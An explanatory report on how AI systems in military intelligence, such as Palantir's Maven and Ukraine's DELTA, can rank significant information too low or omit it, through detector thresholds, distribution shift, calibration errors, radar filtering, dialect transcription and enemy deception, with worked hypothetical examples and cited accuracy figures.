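# How AI-Enabled Military Data Processing Can Down-Rank Significant Information and Alter Mission Outcomes

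## What does it mean for a military system to down-rank information?

Armed forces collect more information from satellites, drones, radars, radio receivers and human sources than their people can possibly review, so software does much of the first sorting. It labels objects in images, scores what it finds, ranks reports and summarizes long documents. Down-ranking happens when the software scores or ranks an item so low that the people who need it do not see it in time. In the extreme case, the software omits the item entirely.

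Most down-ranking is intended and harmless, since a system that ranked nothing low would be useless. It does harm when the system occasionally gives a low rank to information that would have changed what a commander did.

### The systems in use in 2026

The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir, an American company, built for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, starting with labelling drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir then took over, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, described the system as Google Earth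 for war, a map of white dots that each give coordinates, elevation, what is there and whether it is friend or foe.

Palantir has said in demonstrations that Maven draws on more than 150 data sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Manson counted 179 in the version that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, ran in 2024. On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg directed that Maven become a "program of record", with stable long-term funding, by the end of September, according to the Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) quotes a Pentagon official's conference remarks that Maven's users grew from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. Terrill's *US Marine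 Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to every command, including reserves, in October.

Ukraine has its own system, DELTA, a shared digital map of the battlefield. Its Vezha module gathers live video from many drones. *The Heart of War*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), describes how operators watch these streams and place markers on the map. An AI platform, Avengers, automatically searches the same video for enemy equipment.

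Outsiders have limited knowledge of these systems. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, point out that militaries keep much of the design secret and that journalists often seem to repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutinizing it. It is therefore easier to find descriptions of what the software can do than measurements of how well it works.

### One image, from satellite to decision

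In a hypothetical case, a military database lists a warehouse at the edge of a town as an ammunition store. Families who fled the fighting have moved in, and a new satellite image shows their tents and washing lines in the yard.

British doctrine divides the handling of an image into five processes: task, collect, process, exploit and disseminate. American doctrine, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) summarises, divides the work slightly differently and makes analysis a separate category. Both treat the steps as overlapping, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) describes them as neither linear nor circular. For a single image, though, the order is fairly clear and ends with someone's decision.

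Ranking begins before a satellite takes a picture. Satellites cannot photograph everything, so staff rank collection requests by the commander's priorities. If nobody asks about the warehouse, and it lies outside the area covered by every other request, no satellite will photograph it.

Processing turns the raw data into a usable form. Under the British doctrine, people or machines may do this, and scoring starts at this stage. A computer-vision model (software that has learned from labelled pictures to recognise objects) detects objects in an image and typically gives each one a label and a number for the strength of the match. In Maven, a detection appears on the user's screen inside a yellow box. The model has labels only for the kinds of object its builders chose. Manson recounts that early in Project Maven, Microsoft found finer categories too hard and cut them to two, people and vehicles.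 Those models have since improved, but any model is still limited to the labels it has. One with labels for trucks and missile launchers but not for tents will draw no box around the tents in the warehouse yard.

At the analysis step, the image is combined with other information about the place. This is called fusion, and software now does part of it and ranks the results. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) cites a description of Maven's wide-area search algorithms, which combine data from several sensors and give analysts a "priority based" assessment of enemy systems. Users can also set their own rules. Wood and colleagues describe another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, which the company says notifies users when conditions they have defined are met. An analyst who asked only for alerts about trucks at the warehouse would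 not get one about tents.

Dissemination delivers the finding to the people who need it, and software now processes some of the writing too. Maven includes language models that work on documents its users upload, and the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, Terrill notes. A remark about tents can appear in the analyst's full report but not in the paragraph that reaches the commander.

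At the decision stage, Maven can propose and rank aircraft or other weapons for a strike, and it lets the user compare them by distance, fuel and time to the target. By then, the picture may be only a dot with a label. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that the same work used to run through eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Those transfers were slow, but each one put the detection in front of another person, which happens less often in a faster chain.

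### Why anyone filters

Military systems rank information because they collect far more of it than people can review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's imagery. Keeping pace with Maxar alone would take some 31,000 analysts working every day, and the Pentagon collects far more than Maxar does. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody ever watched the footage. The number of items that people have time to examine, the review budget, grows much more slowly than the supply of data.

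Text has the same problem. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reports a June 2026 court statement in which Stanley said that Maven's users put nearly two billion tokens a day (the word fragments used to measure text for language models) through AI on the top-secret network. Stanley equated this with up to 6 million pages. At two minutes a page, 25,000 people would need an eight-hour day to read them. The figure measures model use, so a document that ten people query may well count ten times, but even a tenth of the total is more than any staff could read.

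The other argument for filtering is speed. Matei and Reed cite public reports that preparing strike recommendations from satellite images once took 12 hours and now takes less than a minute. They also cite research by Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis, who found that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. Their article opens with a Ukrainian intelligence officer near Bakhmut who sees the one alert that matters, a halted armoured column, on an uncluttered display and calls in a strike on it. The example fairly illustrates the purpose of filtering, but the officer has no way to weigh the reports that the software kept off the screen.

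The problem predates AI. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian, argued in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) that the United States had plenty of evidence of a coming Japanese attack in 1941 but failed to pick it out. Wohlstetter called the evidence that pointed to the attack "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or contradictory material around it "noise". In September 1941, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the positions of warships in Pearl Harbor by zone. American codebreakers had a translation by early October, but Japan was asking about ships in other ports too, so the message did not stand out. Its meaning seemed plain after the attack, and Wohlstetter also argued that signals are easier to tell from noise in hindsight. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, later blamed intelligence failures in general on analysis more often than on collection. Marlin, then a US Army major,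 cited Heuer's view in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Minimize Information Overload and Cognitive Biases* (2018) as a reason to bring in AI. It is equally a reason to ask whether the software separates signals from noise any better than the officers of 1941 did.

### Significance and its stand-in

An item is significant to the extent that it would change a decision if the decision-maker knew it. Decision theorists have a close relative of this idea, the value of information, and a rough calculation for the warehouse shows how it works. Suppose a commander thinks it 95% likely that the building holds ammunition and no civilians. Destroying an ammunition store is worth 10 units, hitting a building full of families costs 100, and leaving the place alone is worth 0. (The units are arbitrary; only their proportions matter.) The expected value of a strike is then

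0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

which is better than 0, so the commander strikes. Now the new image arrives and raises the probability of families in the building to 90%. The sum becomes

0.10 × 10 − 0.90 × 100 = −89

and the commander holds back. Seeing the image was worth 89 units. A second picture of the same building, very sharp and full of military trucks, would only have confirmed what the commander already believed. For this decision it is worth nothing, yet a model that looks for vehicles would score it far above the picture of the tents.

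A relevance score is the number a system assigns to an item as a proxy for its significance. It usually measures something software can compute from the item itself, such as how closely a shape resembles the tanks in the training pictures or how well a report matches the words of a query. Significance depends on things outside the item, including which decision is pending, what the commander already believes and how much harm a mistake would do. It can also change within hours. The picture of the tents is worth 89 units on the morning of the strike, but it has no value to that strike the next day.

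In routine work, a system's score can be a good guide to what matters for the decision, as when someone looks for tanks using a model trained on pictures of tanks in similar terrain. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) warns that such models tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training, and that operators cannot always tell when this is happening. Letting users type questions ties the score more closely to the decision at hand, but only for the questions they think to ask.

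### Five ways to lose an item

The picture of the tents can fail to reach the commander in several ways, and only some of them leave it recoverable.

- The system never ingests it. Sensors often come with data formats of their own, and a feed that nobody has connected contributes nothing. The image may sit intact on another network.
- Somebody, or an automatic rule, deletes it, perhaps to save storage. No later search can recover it.
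- Its score falls below the threshold, the value under which the system does not show an item or does not keep it. If the system keeps the image, an analyst who looks up the warehouse by its coordinates can still find it.
- It comes too low in a list. The image is available to anyone who scrolls far enough, but with time for 50 entries, an analyst will never see number 400.
- A summary leaves it out. The source document still exists, but the reader of the summary has no cue to open it.

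Strictly speaking, only the threshold and the list involve a score. All five look the same to the commander because the screen shows a warehouse and no tents in each case. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that AI can shape the use of force by determining which facts never appear. Its example is the American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, although the role of AI in that strike remains undisclosed.

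### Counting hits and misses

To measure how often a system misses important information, suppose 10,000 images arrive in a day, 100 of them matter, and analysts have time to review 500. The software flags the 500 with the highest scores.

| | Matters | Does not matter | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged (above the threshold) | 70 | 430 (false alarms) | 500 |
| Not flagged (below the threshold) | 30 (misses) | 9,470 | 9,500 |
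| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all incoming items that matter, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. A false alarm, or false positive, is an item the system flags that does not matter. A miss, or false negative, is an item that matters but the system does not flag. Of the items that matter, recall is the share the system flags, here 70 out of 100, or 70%.

The software in this invented example does much better than chance. The 500 images it flags include 70 of the 100 that matter, while 500 picked at random would include 5 on average. But analysts who review only the flagged images see every false alarm and none of the 30 misses. Overall accuracy is also misleading because so few images matter. The software sorts 95.4% of the images correctly, but a system that flagged nothing would score 99%. Lowering the threshold would recover some of the 30 misses, but it would also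 flag more images than the analysts have time to review.

Ukraine has published a real figure of this kind. In August 2026, its Ministry of Defence stated in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that its detection system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. *Smart weapons*, another ministry release, gives the figure as 70% of the enemy equipment shown in Vezha's video, at 2.2 seconds for each piece. This narrower claim excludes infantry and any tank that no drone has filmed. It is more plausible, since software cannot detect what is not in the picture. Neither text explains how the ministry counted the targets that the software missed. Recall cannot be calculated from the ministry's earlier figure, 12,000 detections a week in 2024, because it does not include the number of misses.

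Recall also gives every target equal weight. The ministry said in *Kateryna Chernohorenko*, its announcement of Vezha's integration into DELTA, that developers were still improving Avengers' ability to detect enemies under camouflage or in dense woods. If those targets are still harder to detect, the missed 30% will include a disproportionate share of what the enemy tried hardest to hide.

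## How can image and sensor processing give a low score to something that matters?

Object detectors draw the yellow boxes on a Maven user's screen and give each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system can miss or discard an object at several points before its box reaches the screen.

### From pixels to boxes

The software first fits the image to the size the model accepts. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested public detectors on military footage at 640 by 640 pixels, a common setting. A frame of 4K drone video is 3,840 pixels wide, so shrinking it to 640 reduces a truck 60 pixels long to 10. Satellite images are larger still, and software usually cuts them into small squares called tiles. Tiling keeps the detail, but the edge of a tile can cut an object in two, and the halves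 may not look much like the whole object.

The model then computes how closely the pixels at thousands of positions in the picture match each kind of object in its training data. For each position, it produces a rectangle and a score for each kind of object. A launcher that resembles the ones in the training pictures might get 0.9, while one under a net with only its front wheels showing might get 0.2.

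A detector usually draws several overlapping boxes around a single truck. Many detectors reduce these with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the next highest remaining box. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

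This works well for duplicates, but it can also delete the box of a second object nearby. Suppose a camera views two launchers at an angle, and each gets a box 40 pixels wide and 20 high, with one box 10 pixels to the side of the other. The boxes share 30 × 20 = 600 of the 1,000 square pixels they cover together, so their overlap is 0.6. If the limit is 0.5, the software deletes the lower-scoring box and the analyst sees one launcher. Some newer detectors learn to give one box per object, so they don't need this step.

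Last comes the threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, the launcher under the net disappears, and its position looks just like an empty field.

### A million tiles and a hundred launchers

The choice of threshold matters most when the objects are rare. In a hypothetical example, a force searches one million tiles for 100 missile launchers, with no more than one launcher in a tile. At a low threshold, the detector flags 95 of the launchers (a recall of 95%) and 1% of the 999,900 empty tiles. That 1% is about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred marks a real launcher.

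The analysts have time for 1,100 tiles, so somebody raises the threshold until the queue fits.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Launchers flagged | 95 | 70 |
| Launchers missed | 5 | 30 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Tiles to review | about 10,100 | about 1,070 |

The analysts can now finish their work, but they don't see 30 launchers. The detector scored 25 of those 30 high enough to pass the first threshold, and the analysts don't see those 25 because of a staffing limit.

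A recall of 70% can also hide much lower recall on one type of launcher. Suppose 90 of the 100 launchers are a common model and 10 are a new one. If the detector flags 68 of the common launchers and 2 of the new ones, overall recall is still 70%, but recall on the new type is 20%. A test report that gives only the total would not show the difference, and the new type may well be the one that worries the commander most.

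### What a miss costs

Decision theory gives a different way to set the threshold, based on what each kind of error costs. Suppose a tile has probability p of containing a launcher. Checking an empty tile wastes some time, at a cost of C_false. Ignoring a tile with a launcher in it costs C_miss. The expected cost of flagging the tile is therefore (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of leaving it is p × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

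(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a launcher is 1,000 times as bad as wasting a check, analysts should look at any tile whose chance of containing a launcher is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

The higher threshold in the example fails this test. It removed 9,024 tiles from the queue, and 25 of them, or 0.28%, held launchers. That is nearly three times the level at which a check is worth making. The force avoided 8,999 wasted checks but accepted 25 misses, which are as bad as 25,000 wasted checks at the assumed rate of 1,000 per miss. In effect, it treated a missed launcher as no worse than 360 wasted checks, though probably nobody in the headquarters chose that number.

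A threshold set by workload also changes for reasons unrelated to danger. If twice as many tiles arrive tomorrow and the number of analysts stays the same, the threshold has to rise, and a launcher that would score just high enough to enter the queue today would be left out.

The cost rule can require 10,000 checks when a force has time for only 1,100, although its formula does quantify the loss from that shortage. The rule also needs scores that are true probabilities, and detector scores often aren't.

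### Rare objects and bad labels

Training adjusts a model to reduce its total error over all the pictures in the training set. If 10,000 pictures show ordinary trucks and 20 show a rare launcher, a model can have a low total error even if it scores the launcher as a truck.

Military equipment is rare in this sense. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of classification failures that used sets of dog and military vehicle pictures, notes that the internet has fewer images of military vehicles than of dogs. One of its three military sets has only 289 samples. The study also notes that the vehicles appear in less varied surroundings. A model trained on pictures of launchers at parades, for example, may come to rely on the tarmac to recognize them.

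According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book on Project Maven, training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. Accurate labels were hard to get. Manson told The Wire China in June 2026 that the project first used volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. Commercial firms then labelled images with varying success. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which oversees part of Maven, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

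When a labeller overlooks an object in the training data, the model learns to treat its shape as background. If the overlooked object is in the test data, the model's failure to detect it isn't counted as a miss because the object isn't in the labels.

Labelling errors can substantially lower a detector's measured performance. For *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) checked a public set of landmine images frame by frame and corrected missing labels, false labels and misplaced boxes. The average precision of one family of detectors then rose by 15 to 20 percentage points on familiar terrain. Average precision rewards a detector for finding objects and for ranking them above false alarms. Part of the gain probably came from more accurate scoring, because the test labels had also contained errors.

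### Small and half-hidden objects

A detector has less visual information about an object that covers few pixels. Researchers usually call an object small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels, and many vehicles in drone or satellite images are smaller than that.

Liezenga and colleagues measured the difference by testing eight families of well-known detectors, none of them trained on military images, on footage from drones in France and ground cameras in Norway. Some of the scenes included snow, rain and trees. The 3,316 frames contained 10,683 labelled people and vehicles, including Soviet-designed tanks and howitzers. The footage has never been public, so the detectors could not have been trained on it.

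No model scored above 10% average precision on small objects seen from the air. On large objects, every model scored at least 41% without further training. Each model also received extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities. On a more lenient version of the score, this training raised one of the better detectors from 17.5% to 27.1% on the aerial footage but lowered it from 26.9% to 18.9% on the ground footage.

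These percentages are not recall, so a score of 10% does not mean that the detector missed nine objects in ten. The stricter score also penalises boxes that fit badly. Some models found a tank but left its gun barrel outside the box, which lowered their scores but would hardly matter to an analyst. Location also confounds the comparison between air and ground, since all the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway. Still, the gap between small and large objects is too wide for badly fitting boxes to explain all of it. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that a force needs training images from its own domain.

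Some of the algorithms that Manson describes process video from vessels with a single camera, and a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt the tracking.

### New places and new equipment

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. Armies are especially exposed to it because they rarely choose where the next war will be and the enemy brings new equipment.

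Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 versions of nine detector families to find harmless replicas of two types of small surface landmine in images from Italy. They then tested the detectors on other Italian images and on images from the United States. For each detector, they chose the threshold that worked best in Italy and kept it for the American test, much as a force would if it deployed a model without adjusting it. The table shows four of the 35 versions. Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are correct.

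| Detector | Recall, Italy | Recall, US | Precision, Italy | Precision, US |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| YOLO26 Small | 81.1% | 18.8% | 90.0% | 59.1% |
| YOLOv12 Small | 84.7% | 39.7% | 91.8% | 45.9% |
| D-FINE XLarge | 76.4% | 36.1% | 91.1% | 97.8% |
| RF-DETR Large | 80.5% | 67.5% | 93.2% | 88.3% |

All 35 models lost accuracy, but by very different amounts. YOLOv12 Small had the highest average precision in Italy but missed 60% of the mines in America. RF-DETR Large was slightly worse in Italy and much better in America. A buyer with only the Italian results would have chosen the model that did much worse in America. Larger models were not reliably more robust than smaller ones of the same family.

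The D-FINE result is the most worrying for anyone who relies on such a tool. In America, the model missed nearly two-thirds of the mines, but almost 98 of every 100 flags it raised were correct. A user who checked those flags would have had good reason to trust it, because it produced hardly any of the false alarms that give users some warning that a model is performing poorly.

A lower threshold would have recovered some of the lost mines but would not have fixed the whole problem. Average precision, which takes all thresholds into account, also fell, from 0.89 to 0.32 for YOLO26 Small. That detector was also ranking real mines below stones and shadows. The experiment does not show which difference caused the drop, because the American images differed in slope, camera angle, distance and mine colour as well as location.

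*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) cites recent benchmarks in which even large models pretrained on huge collections of satellite images were unevenly robust. It also argues that tools for detecting a shift should be judged on speed as well as accuracy, because a force keeps using the model until the warning arrives.

### What is known about Maven's accuracy

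The published figures for Maven cover its object-recognition models. CSIS treats these models as a separate part of the programme, with their output feeding into the Maven Smart System, so the figures do not describe the whole platform.

Distribution shift appeared in the first deployment. In Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), Jack Shanahan, the general who directed the project, said the new location had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training videos, as well as animals that the videos had not shown. He thought the first five days of any deployment were vital for refining the algorithm.

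Accounts of Maven's early performance differ. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report of about 80% accuracy a week after the trials began. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, says that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, and that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. The two figures may measure different things, because a detector can find 80% of the objects in a video while most of its flags are false, as the launcher example shows. Reports about Maven rarely specify whether "accuracy" means the share of objects found or the share of flags that are correct.

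Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

Manson's reporting shows that terrain strongly affected detection. Models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood against green jungle instead of dusty ground. Early in the war in Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The models failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell working tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. The Americans then collected satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv and had the vendors retrain the models. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes calls to Microsoft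 and Amazon for better algorithms overnight. The scores began to recover, but this took time in the opening phase of a war, when a commander may need the detections most.

*Point, click, destroy* reports that well after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten wrong detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, an area 100 kilometres on each side would yield 100,000 false detections, more than any staff could check. The obvious remedy is to raise the detection threshold, but that also loses real targets that score below it.

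No newer accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public. NGA's undated web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving the models "to meet or exceed human detection" among Maven's successes, but gives no numbers. MeriTalk reports that the agency has set formal evaluation criteria and accredited two models, one of them from Maven. Detectors have improved since 2024, so 60% is probably too low for today's models on familiar ground. But in the Pacific, where the military has collected an enormous number of images of Chinese ships since 2023, Manson reported in June 2026 that the models could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer but that accuracy was still lower than anyone wanted.

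People also miss things, and a human accuracy of 84% means about one error in six. Manson recounts that Maven's builders at first struggled even to find a human baseline. During one live raid, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had noticed. In another case, an analyst took 40 seconds to spot a shepherd walking into the area of a planned drone strike. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in under a second.

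### Confident and wrong

A model's scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that about 90% of boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct. Many models are overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data. For example, in 2021 Daniel Simpson, then an Air Force major general, described an experimental targeting tool that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but had a stated confidence of 90%, according to Military Times. Simpson blamed the training data.

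Overconfidence can hide a real object as well as cause false alarms. In many classifiers, the scores for the different labels add up to 1. If the model gives a disguised launcher a score of 0.97 for "civilian truck", at most 0.03 remains for "launcher", and an analyst who asked to see every object scoring above 0.25 for "launcher" gets no alert. A better-calibrated model might have given 0.6 for "civilian truck" and 0.3 for "launcher", which would have triggered the alert.

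It also undermines the cost rule. Suppose a detector gives each tile in a group a 0.02% probability of holding a launcher, when one in 200 actually does. A check is worthwhile at 0.1%, so the rule leaves these tiles unchecked. Given the true probability of 0.5%, it would have called for a check on every one of them.

One remedy is to warn the operator when the model is uncertain. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (Anneken, Burkart et al., 2025) outlines a submarine periscope display that does this. In its example, the classifier cannot determine whether a fishing boat is civilian or military because the harpoon on board has raised the military score, so the display shows a warning and prompts the operator to help. Such a warning would be useful when the scores reflect the model's uncertainty, but it would not have helped with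 Simpson's tool, whose scores were high when it was wrong.

### Motion that looks like clutter

Radar processing filters by movement as well as by appearance. Hills, waves, rain and birds produce unwanted radar echoes called clutter. Much clutter comes from things that are still or slow, so many radars remove any echo whose speed towards or away from the antenna is below a limit. A truck driving straight across the beam barely gets closer to the antenna or farther from it, so the filter removes its echo too.

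The tracker, the software that joins separate detections into the path of one object, acts as a second filter. It predicts where the object will be at the next scan and searches only a limited area around that point, called a gate. An object that brakes or turns sharply can end up outside the gate.

Trackers also wait for several detections before they display an object, because a single echo is often noise. A typical rule might require three detections in five scans. If the radar detects an object on 90% of scans, and scans are independent, the object has a 99% chance of meeting this rule. The chance falls to 50% if the radar detects the object on half of scans, and to 16% if it detects it on 30%. The rule therefore removes most objects with faint echoes, which may include small drones and aircraft built to be hard to detect.

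A real case from North American air defence involved an ordinary speed filter, not AI. After American forces shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon on 4 February 2023, General Glen VanHerck, then head of the North American Aerospace Defense Command, told reporters that the command's radars had filtered out slow objects and that it had since adjusted the filter. Over three days the following weekend, American fighters shot down three more objects. President Biden later said they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. The looser filter helped the command detect small, slow objects, but it also picked up probably harmless ones, which fighters then used missiles to shoot down.

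### Data that never reaches the ground

Satellites and drones often collect more data than their radio links can carry, so engineers have begun to filter the data on board. The European Space Agency's Phi-sat-1, a small satellite launched in September 2020, was an early example. It carried a chip that ran a neural network to recognise cloud, so that it could discard images too cloudy to use and save its link for clear ones.

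Discarding cloudy satellite images is sensible in a survey of crops or ice because little is lost, but in a military search, cloud cover is a poor measure of an image's significance. A rule that drops every image with more than 70% cloud will drop one with 75%, even if the clear quarter shows a launcher and no other satellite will pass for hours.

The same logic applies to a drone that runs a detector on board and transmits only the bounding boxes, or small crops around them. That can be the only practical choice when the enemy is jamming the link. But if the drone deletes everything that scores below the threshold, engineers cannot later run a better model over those images or use them to estimate how much the detector missed.

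Data can also be deleted routinely, without being scored. *Point, click, destroy* reports that when Maven's staff wanted to build an algorithm for hunting submarines, they found that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. Presumably nobody thought the data would be needed again. The staff eventually obtained such data, after some resistance from the Navy. Until then, each wiped drive also left fewer training examples, which leads to low scores later.

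### Deception

An enemy who knows that software is searching for its equipment will try to lower the equipment's scores. Public measurements of how well this works in the field are scarce, and most of the available numbers come from people with a commercial interest.

Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives, when vehicles are moving and uncovered. His figure is a practitioner's estimate, and his company builds drones that leave the final strike to a human operator. Ukraine's defence ministry reports a higher figure, 70%, but for a different system.

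Decoys can take places in the review queue that would otherwise go to real targets. If 500 convincing decoys score above most of the real launchers in the earlier example, they take 500 of the 1,100 places. The score needed for review then has to rise, and real launchers drop out of the queue even though they are no better hidden than before. Wrecks can have a similar effect by accident. When Maven's models could not distinguish destroyed tanks from working ones in Ukraine, each wreck could take up an analyst's time as if it were a live target.

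Laboratory researchers have also shown that deliberately changing an image or an object can push a detector's score below the threshold, sometimes without a change that a person would consider important. These attacks tend to work best when the attacker can study the model. Armies keep their models secret, so the laboratory results probably overstate the danger in the field. Tests of defences also differ from field conditions. Lekhak and colleagues describe earlier work in which a measure of the model's uncertainty helped to flag manipulated images of explosives, but the test images were simulated.

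Deception also shortens the time a test result stays valid, because an enemy, unlike snow, adapts to the detector. An army that loses the vehicles it parks in the open will start to park them under trees. A recall of 70% measured in spring may be well out of date by summer, even if the software and the terrain are the same.

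## How can text processing and language models rank an important report too low or leave it out?

Speech and text usually go through more steps than an image before anyone reads them. Software may transcribe a phone call, translate it, tag it with places and topics, find it in a search, rank it and summarise it. Each step works from the output of the one before, so later steps rarely correct a transcription error.

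In the first section's hypothetical example, a database lists a warehouse as an ammunition store, although families have moved in. Suppose the force intercepts a call in which a man says, in a Levantine dialect of Arabic, that the guests are all sleeping at Abu Samir's store now, even the little ones. The same day, an analyst ends a report on road traffic with the line "Washing lines in warehouse yard, people may be living there." A commander who read either of these would at least order another look before a strike.

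### Speech into text

Primer, an American company, sells a system that covers most of these steps. According to Wood and colleagues' summary of its marketing, the system removes music and any non-Russian speech, translates the rest into English, scans it for places, people and weapons, and produces a bullet-point summary. If that description is accurate, the system would discard a call between two soldiers speaking Chechen before anyone could translate it.

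Speech recognisers make far more errors on dialect than on a standard language. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. In *Sada-ASR*, Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues (2026) tested twelve recognisers in October 2026 on 120 hours of standard Arabic (the language of news and official documents) and eight dialects. The table shows the word error rates of five of the recognisers.

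| Recogniser | Standard Arabic | Egyptian | Syrian | Lebanese |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sada-ASR | 5.6% | 9.5% | 20.2% | 25.0% |
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | 7.0% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 23.1% |
| OpenAI gpt-transcribe | 7.6% | 17.8% | 26.9% | 30.4% |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 8.0% | 14.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| OpenAI Whisper large-v3 | 14.7% | 28.1% | 39.6% | 45.4% |

Khaled and colleagues work for the company that makes Sada-ASR, and they built the test set themselves, so their ranking of the products deserves some caution. But every system in the table does worse on dialect than on standard Arabic. Microsoft's new system makes about half as many errors on Lebanese as Whisper large-v3, which dates from 2023, but all the systems still make at least three times as many errors on Lebanese as on standard Arabic.

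Some of these errors are harmless, because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling and a test can count a readable variant as wrong. Error rates also depend heavily on the recordings used. In *Arab Voices* (2026), 14 models had word error rates of 11% to 34% on one set of Syrian speech and 48% to 56% on another set from Damascus. For *Almieyar* (2026), Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues recorded new speech in 17 dialects so that no model could have been trained on it. The speakers described pictures, and the best system, OpenAI's GPT-4o-transcribe, had a word error rate of 35%. Intercepted calls, with bad lines and people interrupting each other, are probably harder to transcribe.

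An average error rate over all words can also hide errors in the words an analyst most needs. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) ran three speech recognisers on clear English read aloud. One missed 1.5% of common words but 32.9% of very rare ones (those that occur less than about once in three million words), and the other two missed nearly as many of the rare words. Names are often rare, and they make up a small share of the words people say. In *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), the recogniser with the largest gap in accuracy between names and other words got names right about ten percentage points less often, mostly in noisy or whispered recordings, yet this added only 0.2 points to its overall error rate. Names of buildings and other facilities may be harder still. *CV-18 NER* (2026) reports a small Arabic test that combined transcription with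 name tagging, in which an older version of Whisper made 43 errors on about 45 facility names.

Giving a speech recogniser a list of expected words helps. *OSynth* (2026), a study of meeting transcripts, describes a passage in which the software recovered two pieces of jargon only after it received a list of the workplace's terms. A force can list the names it already knows, but nobody would have included Abu Samir's store. Running a second recogniser can also help in part. For 54% of the words that one of Borodin's recognisers missed, at least one of the other two got the word right from the same recording.

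### Slang, code words and translation

Even a perfect transcript can mislead if a word has a local or secret meaning. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (Okatsu, Takada and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models on 100 hard-to-interpret messages from chat groups linked to cybercrime. The better model, GPT-OSS-120B, recovered the meaning of 37 from the message alone and 58 when it also had the 20 messages before and after. It often erred by taking a code word literally, which produced a sensible but wrong reading. Graduate students with the same context averaged about 5 out of 100, and reached 63 only with the whole chat history, web searches and help from a language model. Both models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better, but an intercepted call often comes with no surrounding conversation.

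Wood and colleagues point out that a poorly trained system might also make the opposite error and flag an expression that is harmless in the region where it is used. If fighters elsewhere use "guests" to mean their own men, software could tag the families in the warehouse as a hostile unit.

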